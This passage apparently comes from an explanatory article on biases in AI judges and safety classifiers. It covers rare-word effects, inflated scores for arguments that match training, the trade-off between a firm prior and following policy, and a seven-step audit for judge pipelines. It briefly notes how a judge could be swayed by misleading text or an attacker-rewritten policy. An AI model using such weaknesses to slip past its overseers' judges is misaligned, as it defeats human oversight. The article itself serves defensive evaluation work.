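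- A common word can have a new meaning. "LeBron" is a familiar name, but in one request it was a sexual euphemism, and the explanation changed 38% of verdicts. "Learn Chinese", another familiar phrase used as slang, produced no changes.
- Longer requests contain more words, so their rarest word will tend to be rarer even if the subject is familiar.
- Requests with rare words may be harder to classify, and any added text can tip a close verdict.
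- Every judge gets the same frequency for a word, although their training data differ.

The researchers suggest measuring each judge's perplexity on the request or questioning it about the topic beforehand. Neither method would separate familiarity from difficulty unless the tester also used requests of similar difficulty.

### Higher scores for arguments that match training

A judge's learned views can also affect how it scores an argument. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were, from 1 to 7. The bare claim that drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19 scored 6, while its negation scored 1. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither offers evidence. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B, and it reached 3.4 on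 misinformation. Telling the judges to assess only the rhetoric did not remove the gap.

Rewarding true claims may seem fair, so the researchers also trained a small model on documents about a person who doesn't exist, where truth couldn't explain the scores. After 1,002 documents praising him, the model's score for the claim that he is smart rose from 1 to 6. After 836 documents criticising him, its score for the claim that he is a criminal rose from 1 to 7. These were among the largest changes, while the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points.

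Both versions of the model had read his name many times, so the name's frequency can't explain why the scores moved in opposite directions. But the experiment doesn't rule out familiarity with the statements as the cause. Praise makes "he is smart" more predictable to the model as well as more credible, so a judge that favours predictable text would show the same pattern.

Preference training can strengthen the effect. In one open model, Tulu 3, the gap on misinformation was 2.4 points after fine-tuning on example answers and 3.3 after training on preference pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that Tulu 3's developers had used an AI judge to label such pairs, so the labels may have passed on a judge's leaning. Nobody has tested this by replacing the AI labels with human ones.

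The bias matters for oversight because a judge may have to assess reasoning whose conclusion it would reject. In a test with essays of matched quality, GPT-4o-mini scored well-written ones 2.8 points lower when they argued for a harmful stereotype. A developer who used such a judge to test whether a model can write persuasive misinformation would underestimate the model's ability.

### Does a firm prior protect the judge?

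Alloula and colleagues warn that a judge that changes its verdict easily is also easier to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in legal decisions, where a decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable. In the sports test, resisting the stated policy can even be an advantage. If an attacker had rewritten the policy so that only ball sports were unsafe, a developer would want a judge that still flagged dangerous requests.

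A firm prior helps only when it is right and the context is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges' own knowledge caused errors when they graded answers against a supplied reference, and that common changes to the prompt did not fix this. In a fact-checking test by Zahraei and colleagues, judges received a document supporting a claim that contradicted their training. On misinformation, they overrode the document between 19% (OLMo-3-7B) and 90% (Gemma-2-9B) of the time. A user may sometimes want a judge to override a false document, but doing so is a failure when the task is to check a claim against that document.

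A good safety judge would follow the developer's policy but resist being swayed by the text it judges, which may come from a model or user with a reason to mislead. A judge that is slow to follow a policy may still be easily swayed by other context. Nemotron Safety Guard changed its verdicts more than any other judge when given extra context, relevant or not, yet was one of the worst at following the sports policy. Across the 13 judges, responsiveness to context and responsiveness to policy were not significantly correlated, although 13 is too few to rule out a moderate link. Developers therefore have to test each kind of responsiveness separately.

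### An audit a team could run

The audit should use the same model, prompt and settings as the real pipeline, since Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections rarely transfer between prompts.

1. Measure the noise. Run a few hundred items twice without changing anything. Without this baseline, a tester could mistake random changes, like those of GPT-OSS-120b in the summary experiments, for bias.

2. Build matched pairs. Write the same content in common and rare wording, as Xu and colleagues did with terse and elaborate wording, and have people who don't know the purpose check that the two versions are equally good. If each pair gives one independent verdict, about 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.4. For a judge that scores arguments, add pairs with equally strong cases for opposite conclusions, to test for the effect Zahraei and colleagues found.

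3. Cross the labels. For a pairwise judge, test both orders of the answers with both assignments of letters. For a safety judge, run the same policy with SAFE and UNSAFE, then with 1 and 2 while still calling it a safety policy, and then with 1 and 2 and no mention of safety. A difference between the first two versions comes from the verdict words, and a difference between the last two comes from the mention of safety. Keep the layout the same throughout, and swap the meanings of 1 and 2 in half the runs.

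4. Change the policy. Write one version that says the same thing in different words and one that reverses the correct verdict on a known set of items. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that judges reacted about as strongly to meaningless rewrites as to real changes, so a high rate of changed verdicts isn't enough. Count how many of the required changes the judge made and how many it made without a reason.

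5. Compare rare-word subsets. Divide real items into groups by word frequency, and match the groups for subject, length and difficulty. Add a separate group of common words with new meanings, such as "LeBron", because a frequency count will miss them. Compare error rates as well as changed verdicts, since a changed verdict may be a correction. If the judge's probabilities are available, repeat the comparison with perplexity.

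6. Check against people. Have at least two people label a random sample from every subset without seeing the judge's verdicts. Labelling only the items where judges disagree would miss the errors they share. The same labels can test any correction. The publisher Manning, summarising Lambert's chapter, describes pipelines that send hard or sensitive cases to people and leave the bulk to AI, and the audit can show which cases those should be.

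7. If the verdicts feed into training, compare the model's writing before and after. Count stock phrases, rare words and average length on a fixed set of prompts. The boilerplate in *Constitutional AI* was easy to see in the trained model's answers, whereas a 60/40 leaning is hard to notice in any single label.
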